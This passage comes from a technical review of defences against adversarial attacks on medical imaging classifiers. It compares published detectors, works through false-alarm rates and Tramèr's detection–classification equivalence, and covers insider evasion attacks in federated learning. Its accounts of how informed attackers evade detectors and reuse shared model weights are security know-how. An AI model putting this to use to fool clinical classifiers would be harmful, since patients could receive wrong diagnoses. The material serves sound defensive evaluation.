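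A Gaussian model can also be fitted without attacked images, since its averages and spreads come from clean scans alone. In *Features Normalisation and Standardisation (FNS)*, Mohandas and Manwani (2023) fitted a single Gaussian to the features of clean chest X-rays and based the threshold on 95% of them. Their reported F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, were between 88.5% and 92.2% on raw features and 100% for all four attacks after the features were rescaled. The paper does not give the perturbation budget or specify whether the 1,000 clean X-rays in the test were among those used to fit the model.

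Results on retinal OCT scans were much less clear-cut. In *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, Li, Pan and Zhu (2020) fitted a mixture of Gaussians for each diagnosis to 4,000 clean scans and tested the method against PGD with ε = 0.005. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For an ordinarily trained classifier, scores averaged 0.852, ranging from 0.802 for diabetic macular oedema to 0.897 for neovascularisation.

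Li and colleagues also added up every kind of mistake: clean scans misread, clean scans wrongly rejected, and attacked scans that went undetected and got a wrong diagnosis. For the same classifier, the detector scored fairly well across all thresholds, but at the threshold actually used it lowered this total only from 0.965 to 0.892 per test scan. When they made the classifier itself more resistant through adversarial training, the average area rose to 0.973. That figure is hard to compare with 0.852 because the area depends on the mix of clean and attacked scans, and successful attacks had fallen from 885 to 136.

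### A second network trained on attacks

It is also possible to skip the geometry and let a network learn the difference. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained the diagnostic network first and then froze its weights. They made an attacked copy of every training image, which gave a balanced set twice the original size. A small second network branches off from one of the main network's inner layers and outputs p, the probability that the image is adversarial. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which here is

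−[ a ln p + (1 − a) ln(1 − p) ],

where a is 1 for attacked images and 0 for genuine ones.

In experiments on photographs, detectors trained on one attack also recognised similar and weaker ones. Feinman and colleagues objected that such a detector learns from only some of the possible attacks, and nobody knows how much of the full range they cover. The objection applies to any detector trained on attacked images, including the LID detector and the weighted version of the Mahalanobis score. A Gaussian fitted to clean scans avoids this problem, but it flags anything unusual, whether or not an attacker caused it.

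### Near-perfect detection on retinas, X-rays and skin

Ma and colleagues tested four detectors on the same three diagnoses they had attacked. These were kernel density, LID and two detectors trained directly on the feature vector. One of those two was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the other used a coarsened version of the vector. The ranges below cover four attacks (FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and Carlini–Wagner).

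| Detector, AUC in % | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100 | 99.29–100 | 100 |
| Feature vector, random forest | 99.97–100 | 99.97–100 | 98.65–99.78 |
| Coarsened feature vector | 98.87–99.95 | 87.63–99.16 | 86.53–95.45 |
| LID | 94.20–99.63 | 78.40–96.92 | 64.83–95.90 |

Detectors using kernel density or the plain feature vector scored above 98% in every test. The same kinds of detector often score below 80% against some of these attacks on everyday photographs. LID did worst against FGSM, the crudest of the four attacks. The skin results come from a small sample of 426 images for training the detectors and 107 for testing them.

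Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to where the perturbation takes effect. Their heat maps show which image regions drove each prediction. On a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the focus from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On scans, it moved the focus away from the lesion to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. The model's inner layers also respond to a genuine scan only in a small area, so disturbances elsewhere stand out. A photograph already activates large areas, which makes the same disturbance hard to distinguish.

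The second half of this explanation matters more, because these attacks also change pixels all over a photograph, so spreading beyond the object cannot by itself make scans easier to protect. The evidence consists mainly of maps for example images, from attacks that could alter the whole scan. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack aimed at the diseased region might produce features that look genuine.

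They also report that detectors trained on FGSM or PGD recognised the other attacks with an AUC of 100% on all three kinds of image. This result is weaker than it looks because they trained the detector on both subsets of images and then tested it on other attacks against the same images, so it had already learned from the genuine versions. Consistent with this, a detector trained on PGD scored 100% against FGSM on skin images, while one trained and tested on FGSM, with different images for training and testing, scored 98.65%.

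Detectors are not guaranteed to score highly on X-rays either. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Chahid, Chahid and colleagues, 2026) used 14,410 X-rays from routine practice. Its detector combined a small network applied to the pixels with a random forest applied to image statistics, such as the lopsidedness of the grey levels and the spread of energy across fine and coarse detail. Against PGD, the AUC was 0.863 at ε = 0.003 and 0.919 at ε = 0.006. On a test set that was half clean and half attacked, the detector wrongly flagged 108 clean images and missed 244 attacked ones. The perturbation limits were close to the single grey level in Ma and colleagues' attacks, so perturbation size is unlikely to explain the gap. A more likely reason is that this detector did not use the feature vectors of the diagnostic model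 under attack.

### Cancer imaging and smaller perturbations

Joel and colleagues compared five detectors on 1,018 chest CT scans with 2,600 lung nodules, mammograms of 1,696 lesions and brain MRI scans of 831 patients. For each type of scan, a VGG16 network, an older convolutional design, classified the lesion as malignant or not.

Two of the detectors, ResNet50 and DenseNet-121, were complete networks that took the image itself as input. The other three took feature vectors from a DenseNet-121 and classified them with logistic regression, a random forest or a support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest possible gap. Joel and colleagues trained all five on images made by the basic iterative method and tested them on images from that attack and from FGSM and PGD. The table gives detection accuracy against PGD, which is the share of clean and attacked images that the detector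 labelled correctly. The first figure in each cell is for ε = 0.004 and the second is for ε = 0.008.

| Detector, accuracy in % | Chest CT | Mammography | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 90.0 / 92.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 80.5 / 93.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.1 / 96.9 | 75.6 / 84.2 | 93.9 / 95.3 |
| Support vector machine | 92.6 / 96.2 | 74.4 / 82.0 | 83.9 / 84.1 |
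| Random forest | 90.6 / 95.8 | 67.1 / 78.9 | 86.9 / 97.9 |

ResNet50 was the best detector on CT and mammography, but logistic regression beat it on MRI. Against FGSM at ε = 0.004, ResNet50 scored only 73.3% on MRI, where guessing would score 50%. A hospital therefore could not assume that the best detector for one type of scan would also be the best for another.

Detection became harder as the perturbation shrank. Training the detector on smaller perturbations helped until they became too small for it to learn the difference. Joel and colleagues find this tolerable because attacks too faint to detect also did little damage to the classifier. That argument is only partly convincing, because PGD at ε = 0.004 reversed nearly every MRI diagnosis, yet the ResNet50 detector still misclassified about one image in ten. On the X-ray classifier studied by Ma and colleagues, PGD did severe damage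 at less than a third of that perturbation size.

Stronger attacks can also be harder to detect. *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* (2025) describes a test on photographs in which detectors were trained at one attack strength and tested at others. The accuracy of three older detectors fell by up to 27 percentage points as the attacks grew stronger. A detector tuned to one size of perturbation may therefore fail on smaller or larger ones.

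Joel and colleagues then asked how much detection helps the final diagnosis, compared with adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked images). They used equal numbers of clean images and images attacked with the basic iterative method at ε = 0.004.

| Correct diagnoses, % | Chest CT | Mammography | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.6 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Detection (ResNet50) | 75.6 | 76.4 | 74.1 |
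| Adversarial training | 75.8 | 66.6 | 87.9 |
| Both | 77.6 | 70.4 | 80.0 |

Detection worked better for mammography, adversarial training worked better for MRI, and the two were level on CT. Combining them gave the best result only on CT. The rows are not quite comparable, because with detection, Joel and colleagues removed the flagged images and counted only the clean images and the attacks that got through. The 76.4% for mammography is therefore the classifier's usual accuracy on clean images, and patients with attacked images got no diagnosis, whereas the adversarially trained model had to classify every image.

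The MRI figures also give a rough idea of which errors the detector made. Its accuracy against this attack was 85.8%, and 74.1% of diagnoses were correct. These figures are consistent with a detector that missed about 28% of the attacked scans and flagged almost no clean ones, but a detector with the opposite errors would have the same overall accuracy. The study covers only one classifier design, and the attacker always had the weights.

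### Adding noise and checking whether the diagnosis holds

A detector can also test how firmly the model holds its answer. Feinman and colleagues did this by running each image through the network 50 times with different units switched off at random and measuring how much the output varied. Combined with kernel density, this gave AUCs of 85–93% on standard sets of digits and photographs. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, disturb the scan instead of the network:

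1. The classifier computes the probability of disease for the scan.
2. The computer adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the classifier runs again.
3. It repeats this with fresh noise, eight times in all, and takes the median change in the probability.
4. It flags the scan if the change exceeds θ = 2 · std(t), where t stands for the changes measured in the same way on clean scans.

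If the changes on clean scans followed a normal distribution, about 5% would lie beyond two standard deviations, so the threshold roughly sets the false positive rate in advance. The test needs eight extra runs of the classifier per scan, but no second network and no attacked images for training.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that the noise overwhelms the adversarial perturbation, which was at most 0.01 for three of their four attacks, but barely affects the scan itself. This cannot be the whole explanation, because adding noise does not remove the perturbation. In the linear classifier used earlier to illustrate an attack, noise of this size would typically move the score by about 0.07, while the attack moved it by 2.0. The test must therefore depend on the curvature of real networks. Attacked scans probably lie in narrow regions where a small random change can restore the original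 answer.

The way the researchers generated the attacks may have made detection easier. Each iterative attack stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, which leaves the scan just across the model's decision boundary. An attacker who continued would get a more confident wrong answer. *DNNShield* (2022), an earlier defence that also measured how outputs change under noise, needed stronger noise to expose adversarial images that the model misclassified with high confidence.

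The researchers used chest X-rays of children, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, with three networks for each. The table gives the share of attacked scans detected, followed by the false positive rate, averaged over the four attacks.

| Detected / false positives, % | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1 / 2.5 | 97.9 / 2.2 | 93.0 / 4.3 |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3 / 3.7 | 98.1 / 1.8 | 93.7 / 4.4 |
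| ViT-B16 (a vision transformer) | 92.2 / 4.0 | 94.1 / 2.2 | 89.0 / 2.3 |

The mean detection rate was 94.8%, with 3.0% false positives. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs with ResNet50V2. The researchers also tested the Mahalanobis detector, which was less accurate on every model and raised more false alarms. They tried five noise levels and chose 0.03 because it worked best across the models. They apparently made this choice using the same test images, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

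These averages leave out scans that the classifier had misread before any attack and scans on which the attack failed to change the answer. A further table includes both groups for one case, ResNet50V2 on chest X-rays, with a threshold set by hand. Detection there is 86.1% at 3.0% false positives, compared with 99.1% in the main results. Leaving out just the misread scans raises detection from 86.1% to 93.8%, because the test flagged only about 15 of those 67 X-rays.

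Leaving out failed attacks is defensible if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses, because a failed attack does not cause one. It is harder to defend if the hospital wants to know when someone is tampering with its files. In the same table, the test worked best on the easy cases, with detection reaching 98.0% at 1.8% false positives on the 429 X-rays that the classifier had originally read correctly and with high confidence.

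### A hundred attacked scans in a million

Most of these experiments used about as many attacked images as clean ones. In a hospital, attacked scans would be rare. Nobody knows how rare, but suppose 100 scans in every million have been altered. According to NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026), England carried out 50.8 million imaging tests in the year to March 2026, so a million scans is about one week of imaging for the whole country.

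At the mean rates of the noise test, the detector would catch 0.948 × 100 ≈ 95 of the altered scans. It would also flag 0.03 × 999,900 ≈ 30,000 untouched ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 30,000) ≈ 0.3%.

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for intruders. Raising detection from 94.8% to 100% would add five real alarms a week without reducing the 30,000 false ones.

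The next table shows the effect of other false positive rates. The first three rows keep detection at 94.8%, which is generous because a stricter threshold would also miss more attacks. The last row keeps the noise test's own threshold but assumes 5% of scans have been altered.

| Altered scans per million | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
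| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 50,000 | 3% | 47,400 | 28,500 | 62% |

The false positive rate a hospital could tolerate depends on how it responds to alarms. At the assumed rate of attack, a hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day receives one altered scan every ten days. At a 3% false positive rate, its staff would also have to check about 300 false alarms in those ten days. If each check took five minutes, they would spend 25 hours on false alarms for every altered scan. Most staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before then. An automatic check, such as comparing the file with the scanner's own copy, would make a 3% rate tolerable, but a hospital with such a check could run it on every scan and would not need the detector.

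In routine screening, the false positive rate would have to be nearer 0.01% for about half of the alarms to be real. If the changes on clean scans followed a normal distribution, raising the noise test's threshold from two standard deviations to four would achieve that rate. The real distribution may have heavier tails, which would produce more false positives, and the study does not report how many attacks the test would still catch at the higher threshold.

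Existing test sets are also too small to confirm such a low rate. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean scans, as Mohandas and Manwani's results imply theirs did, could still have a true rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million clean scans. Confirming a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean scans with no false alarms.

The current detectors are better suited to an audit. Suppose an insurer suspects one clinic and examines 1,000 of its scans, of which 50 have been altered. The noise test would flag about 47 of the altered scans and 28 or 29 of the genuine ones, so most of the flagged scans would be altered. The insurer could also learn something from the total alone, because an honest clinic would have about 30 flagged scans in 1,000, give or take about 5, and this one would have about 76. It would first have to rule out a new scanner, which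 could raise the total just as much.

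## Why high detection scores do not establish security

Suppose a study reports that a detector catches 98% of attacked scans. To conclude that a hospital using it is secure, a reader has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The researchers attacked a set of scans, and the detector caught 98% of them.
2. It flagged few enough genuine scans for a hospital to keep it switched on.
3. Real attackers will produce scans like the ones in the test.
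4. The detector will therefore catch about 98% of real attacks.

An experiment measures how often a detector catches the test attacks, and may also measure false alarms. It cannot show that real attacks will resemble the test attacks, because an attacker who learns about the detector can change the attack. For an ordinary diagnostic test, it is reasonable to assume that future cases will resemble the test cases, since a disease such as pneumonia does not change its appearance in response to a classifier.

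An attacker with a copy of the detector could get past it simply by trying many versions of an altered scan. If each version has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. Versions of the same scan would not really be independent, but an adaptive attack doesn't rely on luck, because it searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. The 98% detection rate is an average over attacks that ignored the detector, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch attacks that take it into account.

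### Ten detectors re-examined

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, using images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, who had all its details, or who knew its design but had to train their own copy.

Two of the detectors were networks trained to recognise attacked images. On images of digits, they caught about 98% of attacks by people who did not know about the detectors. Informed attackers evaded both every time, and the average distance between the original and altered images rose by only about 10%. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On photographs, both detectors performed poorly even against unaware attackers, flagging 40% of genuine images when set to catch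 70% of attacks.

Feinman and colleagues' kernel density method did better on digits. Informed attackers still evaded it, but the average distance between the original and altered images rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people could begin to notice the changes. The method did not work at all on photographs. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors, and six were much less effective than believed even when the attacker made no attempt to evade them.

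Feinman and colleagues' other detector, which switches off parts of the network at random, held up best. On photographs, it caught 95% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack largely failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then found that the attack's search method worked poorly, and their redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. Testing only the first attack would have made the defence look partly successful. On photographs, the redesigned attack needed changes about five times larger than without the detector, but they remained imperceptible.

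Scans are very different from digits and small photographs, and Ma and colleagues' detectors scored much higher on scans. However, researchers have since made adversarial medical images whose features such detectors classify as normal.

More recent detectors also do worse against informed attackers. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used a model that matches images with text to measure how strongly an image matches 70 general descriptions and how stable those matches are when the image changes slightly. On CIFAR-10, their detector's AUC was 98.9% against ordinary PGD and 82.4% against a version that took the detector into account. Against such detector-aware attacks, the Mahalanobis detector scored 74.1%, kernel density 72.8% and local intrinsic dimensionality 68.4%. The ordinary and detector-aware experiments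 had slightly different set-ups, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole drop.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a good enough detector can be turned into a robust classifier. This is a more general reason for doubt than these results, which could mean only that nobody has found the right detector yet.

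Let g be an ordinary classifier, x an untouched scan with true diagnosis y, and x' an altered version. The robust risk of g at distance ε is

R(g, ε) = E[ max 1{ g(x') ≠ y } ],

where the maximum runs over every x' within ε of x, and E is the average over patients. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Robust risk is therefore the share of patients for whom some permitted change produces a wrong diagnosis, and robust accuracy is 1 minus this share.

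Now let f be a classifier with a detector attached. It returns either a diagnosis or ⊥, which means that it rejects the scan. Its robust risk with rejection is

R_rej(f, ε) = E[ max 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x') ∉ {y, ⊥} } ].

For each patient, the model f must diagnose the untouched scan correctly, and it must either correctly diagnose or reject every altered version. Rejecting an untouched scan counts as an error, because otherwise a detector that rejected everything would score perfectly.

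Tramèr proved that if f has a robust risk with rejection of β at distance ε, it is possible to build a classifier g whose robust risk is at most β at distance ε/2. The new classifier handles an incoming scan x' as follows:

1. Run f on x'. If f returns a diagnosis, output it.
2. If f rejects x', search for any image z within ε/2 of x' that f accepts, and output f's diagnosis of z.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

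To see why this works, take a patient for whom f succeeds at distance ε, and let the attacker move the scan x by at most ε/2. If f accepts the altered scan x', its diagnosis must be y, because x' is well within ε of x. If f rejects x', the search in step 2 is certain to find something, since the original scan x is itself within ε/2 of x' and f accepts it. The search may find a different image z, but by the triangle inequality,

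d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x') + d(x', z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Within that distance, f returns only y or a rejection. Since f accepted z, it must have returned y, so g gives the right answer. Therefore g is robust for every patient for whom f is robust. It is also at least as accurate as f on untouched scans, because it returns f's answer whenever f gives one.

With ε = 8/255, for example, the attacker may change each pixel by up to four grey levels. The search then moves each pixel by up to four more, so every pixel in z stays within eight levels of the original.

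The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier g is well defined, but nobody could use it in a clinic because its search is too large. On a 224 × 224 scan, each pixel can take nine values within four grey levels of its current one, which gives 9⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ candidate images, a number with almost 48,000 digits. Faster searches exist, but they may miss an accepted image.

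### From a classifier to a detector

The converse also holds. Given a classifier g with robust risk β at distance ε/2, we can build a detector that runs g on the incoming scan and searches for any image within ε/2 of the scan that g diagnoses differently. The detector rejects the scan if it finds such an image and otherwise outputs g's diagnosis.

If g is robust at ε/2 for a patient, it gives the correct diagnosis y to every image within ε/2 of the untouched scan x, so the detector accepts x and diagnoses it correctly. If an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result x' with some diagnosis, then g gives that diagnosis to every image within ε/2 of x'. The image halfway between x and x' is within ε/2 of both, so g diagnoses it as y, and the accepted diagnosis must also be y.

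Robust detection at ε and robust classification at ε/2 are thus equally hard if computing time is unlimited. Allowing a system to reject inputs doubles the size of the change it can withstand. However, when a detector is built from a robust classifier, its accuracy on untouched scans equals the classifier's robust accuracy, which is usually lower than the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, give some support for the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a classifier with a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255 with a detector guaranteed to reach 37% against perturbations twice as large, up to 8/255.

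### What fourteen published detectors implied

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the second is that a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. By the theorem, such a detector could be turned into a slow classifier with exactly the performance in the first claim. Most researchers would doubt the first claim immediately, because the best classifiers of the time reached about 79% at 4/255 without extra training data. The second may seem more believable because people tend to assume that detection is easier.

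Tramèr then applied this comparison to 14 published detectors. Few of them reported robust risk with rejection, so Tramèr estimated it from three error rates:

robust risk with rejection ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate.

The sum may count some images twice, in which case the published claim was even stronger than the estimate. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Three of the 12 use methods already described here:

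| Detector | Images | ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID (Ma, Li and colleagues) | Digits | 4.2 (total distance) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (total distance) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (per pixel) | at least 81% | 59% |

High detection scores do not establish security, mainly because most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as if they held for every attack. Some papers tried adaptive attacks, but these were probably weak. For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported good detection of adaptive attacks on digits at a distance of 8.9. That is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed that distance could replace one digit with another.

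### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, a robust detector is still possible, but building one would also solve a problem on which progress has been slow. Anyone who claims to have built one should therefore expect the same scrutiny as someone who claims to have solved that problem directly.

A strong detection claim is less suspicious if unlimited computing time would make robust classification easier, because a very good detector might then exist without any breakthrough in practical classifiers. Tramèr thinks this unlikely because robustness seems to be limited by data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, the defence with the longest record of surviving new attacks, reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images and makes errors only on new ones. The slow classifier in the theorem needs no more training data than the detector.

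A defence can in principle benefit from extra computation after it receives the input, but there is little sign so far that this helps image classifiers. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a task on which, under cryptographic assumptions, such a defence beats every fixed model with the same training budget. The task allows many valid answers per question, so it is quite unlike diagnosis. They also cite tests by Croce and colleagues in which no defence of this kind did better than fixed models against adaptive attacks.

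The theorem also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, violates this inequality, so the theorem does not apply to patch detectors.

More importantly for medical detectors, the theorem is about the worst case. An AUC of 99% against four fixed attacks describes only those attacks, so it neither contradicts the theorem nor shows robustness, and Tramèr could derive no useful bound from papers that reported only AUC. The near-perfect scores on retinal images and X-rays may be correct, but they do not measure how the detectors perform against an informed attacker.

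A detector with such scores may still stop someone who downloads a standard attack program and does not know that the hospital checks for its traces. Many real attackers are unsophisticated. A taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev et al., 2025) describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing gradients. However, a detector trained on PGD noise may not recognise a blurred or cropped scan.

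The protection may also weaken over time. A clinic that sends altered scans to an insurer every month would see which claims the insurer questions, and so would gradually become aware of the detector.

### The noise test and the missing adaptive attack

In their conclusion, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the strengths of the noise test, which flags a scan if added noise shifts the diagnosis too much. However, they report no experiment in which anyone tried to craft such an attack.

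Their supporting argument is more cautious. They write that the test resists adaptive attacks only to the extent that it is difficult to make an attack that still works after noise is added. This is reasonable, but it does not establish how difficult that is. Some adversarial images still work after considerable distortion, including the ones that Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed. The closest precedent is a randomised test that also looked for unstable predictions, which Carlini and Wagner eventually defeated.

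Tramèr's formula gives a rough idea of what the claim would imply. On chest X-rays, the ResNet50V2 classifier misread about 6% of untouched images. Against PGD with changes of up to 0.01, the noise test missed 0.7% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of clean images. If these rates held for every possible attack of that size, the robust accuracy with rejection would be at least

100 − 6 − 2.9 − 0.7 = 90.4%.

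The theorem would then yield a slow classifier with the same robust accuracy at 0.005, or slightly more than one grey level. That would be a strong result but not an absurd one, because the task has only two classes and the permitted change is less than a third of the 4/255 in the CIFAR-10 example. The theorem therefore does not discredit the noise test. Noise may well force an attacker to make larger changes, as randomness did in 2017, and those changes might be visible on a scan. Until someone attacks the test with full knowledge of how it works, its resistance to adaptive attacks is a conjecture.

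### What a sound evaluation reports

Carlini and Wagner ended their paper with recommendations for testing detectors, and later work has added to them. Together, they suggest that a study should do the following:

- Test the detector against an attacker who has all its details and has designed the attack for it. NIST cites work that defeated 13 defences with attacks tailored to each one.
- Show that the attack was a serious attempt. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which calls for several different attacks and for checks that each has converged, meaning that more steps no longer improve it.
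- Use reliable attack software and give every defence the same computing budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that faulty code and unequal budgets create a false sense of security, and offer a benchmark, AttackBench, that ranks existing implementations.
- Count an attack as successful if the scan gets a wrong diagnosis and also passes the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures robust accuracy in this way, using images that the classifier read correctly before the attack.
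- State the perturbation budget and verify that the altered images stay within it.
- Report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest 1%, although routine screening in a hospital would need a much lower one.
- Report robust risk with rejection, so that readers can compare the detector with robust classifiers at half the distance.
- Use more than one dataset and publish the code.

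AutoAttack, a popular collection of four attacks, handles some of this automatically because its settings are fixed and it checks for convergence. It attacks the classifier but not any detector used alongside it, so it is only a starting point here.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, meet much of this standard. They trained a second network, the detector, to check the classifier's answers, using attacks aimed at both networks. They evaluated the pair by attacking it directly with several methods, including AutoAttack images refined to evade the detector. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 and a false positive rate of about 5.5%, 57% of the PGD attacks got through. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate was 21.5%. Neither result is obvious from the AUC of 79%.

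Tramèr's formula converts these figures to a robust accuracy of roughly 30%. This is plausible because it is far below the 79% that classifiers reach at half the distance. The detector still did substantially better than the older ones in the same study, which the researchers attacked just as directly. Its protection also depended on how they measured the size of the change. When they limited the total distance instead of the change to each pixel, about 96% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded.

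## What federated training changes for an attacker

Informed attackers have evaded detectors that caught nearly all uninformed attacks, so a model's security depends partly on how hard it is for attackers to learn about it. An outsider may have difficulty doing so, but a hospital in a federation receives the model from the server in every round.

### Local images and a shared model

The claim that keeping images local makes a model safer assumes that attackers need the training images and that the model stays secret.

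Local storage protects the images. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) lists less sharing of personal data and less damage from large breaches among the technique's benefits. Local storage protects the diagnosis much less, because it mainly hinders attackers who must build a substitute model. Any protection it gives the diagnosis therefore depends largely on the model staying secret.

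In standard federated learning, every client has a copy of the model. Suppose ten hospitals train a classifier for retinal scans, and an attacker takes over a workstation at one of them. The attacker can copy the weights and use PGD to alter a scan until the copy misclassifies it. The other nine hospitals use the same model, so the scan fools theirs too. The attacker still has to get the scan into another hospital's system, perhaps with a referral, or submit it to an insurer that uses the model. But the updates sent to the server during training show no sign of the attack, because the attacker sends honest ones and, unlike in a poisoning attack, doesn't tamper with the model.

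Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) compared inside and outside attackers in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, using small photographs (CIFAR-10) and celebrities' faces (CelebA) divided unevenly among 40 clients. The outside attacker trained a substitute model by federated averaging from a different random start. They also tested clients that trained alone, and a personalised form of federated learning in which each client combines several jointly trained models in proportions suited to its data.

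| Accuracy, % | No attack | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, photographs | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| One shared model, faces | 78 | 0 | 13 |
| Personalised models, photographs | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| Personalised models, faces | 81 | 13 | 26 |
| Clients training alone, photographs | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| Clients training alone, faces | 61 | 37 | 34 |

On photographs, the insider did little more damage to the shared model than the outsider, whose substitute model was already very similar to the shared one. The gap was much wider when the clients had used adversarial training, with accuracy at 77% under the outsider's attack and 30% under the insider's. A hospital that tested such a defence only against outsiders would greatly overestimate its protection.

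A federation could try to hide the weights from its members. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) gives the example of Google's phone keyboard, where a participant would have to break into the app or decrypt its traffic to get the model. Hospitals could run software that hides the model in the same way, but their administrators control the computers it runs on.

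An insider without access to the model's weights would still have useful training data. Li and colleagues simulated a federation of 100 clients with CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker a few clients' images, but no weights, to train a substitute model. They took the altered images that fooled the substitute and measured the share that also fooled the federated model, counting only images that both models had classified correctly before alteration. With one client's data, this transfer rate was about 36%, provided the attacker started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and added artificially varied copies of the training images. With seven clients' data, it was about 80%. In a federation of ten clients, which is closer to a typical group of hospitals, one client's data gave a rate above 60%.

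### Early tests on MRI and pathology

In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) tested the insider threat on medical images. They used 1,437 MRI images to detect meningioma and 1,426 to detect glioma (two types of brain tumour), and 2,150 microscope images to detect cancer in lymph nodes. Three clients with differing data trained a small convolutional network for 50 rounds, making 20 passes through their own images in each round. Each client took a turn as the attacker, with 100 test images per task. The attacker knew the network's design and the global weights but did not interfere with training.

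The clients' models differed slightly because the researchers used differential privacy, which limits the size of the weights and adds random noise to them to conceal any one patient's contribution. Attacks succeeded less often on the other clients' models than on the attacker's own. Darzi and colleagues still considered the noise an unreliable defence, and too much of it would reduce accuracy.

A federation also gives the attacker earlier versions of the model. In a second paper, *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (2023), Darzi, Dubost and colleagues used information from the last ten rounds to choose a better starting point for the attack. The table compares one step from that point with ordinary PGD. Attack success is the share of images whose predicted label changed, averaged over all three clients.

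| | Accuracy before attack, % | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 40 steps | One step, using past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 84.1 | 27.5 | 33.0 | 63.9 |
| Glioma | 61.8 | 51.8 | 63.8 | 70.6 |
| Lymph node | 77.0 | 61.0 | 82.3 | 90.9 |

For a batch of MRI images, the new method's single step took about 0.2 seconds and the ordinary attack's 40 steps took 6.8 seconds. This comparison is biased towards the new method. The ordinary attack was allowed to change each normalised pixel value by up to 0.05, but it moved each pixel by only 0.001 per step, so 40 steps covered at most 0.04. It had probably not finished, which would also explain why doubling the steps helped so much. The 0.2 seconds also apparently excludes the work the attacker does during training.

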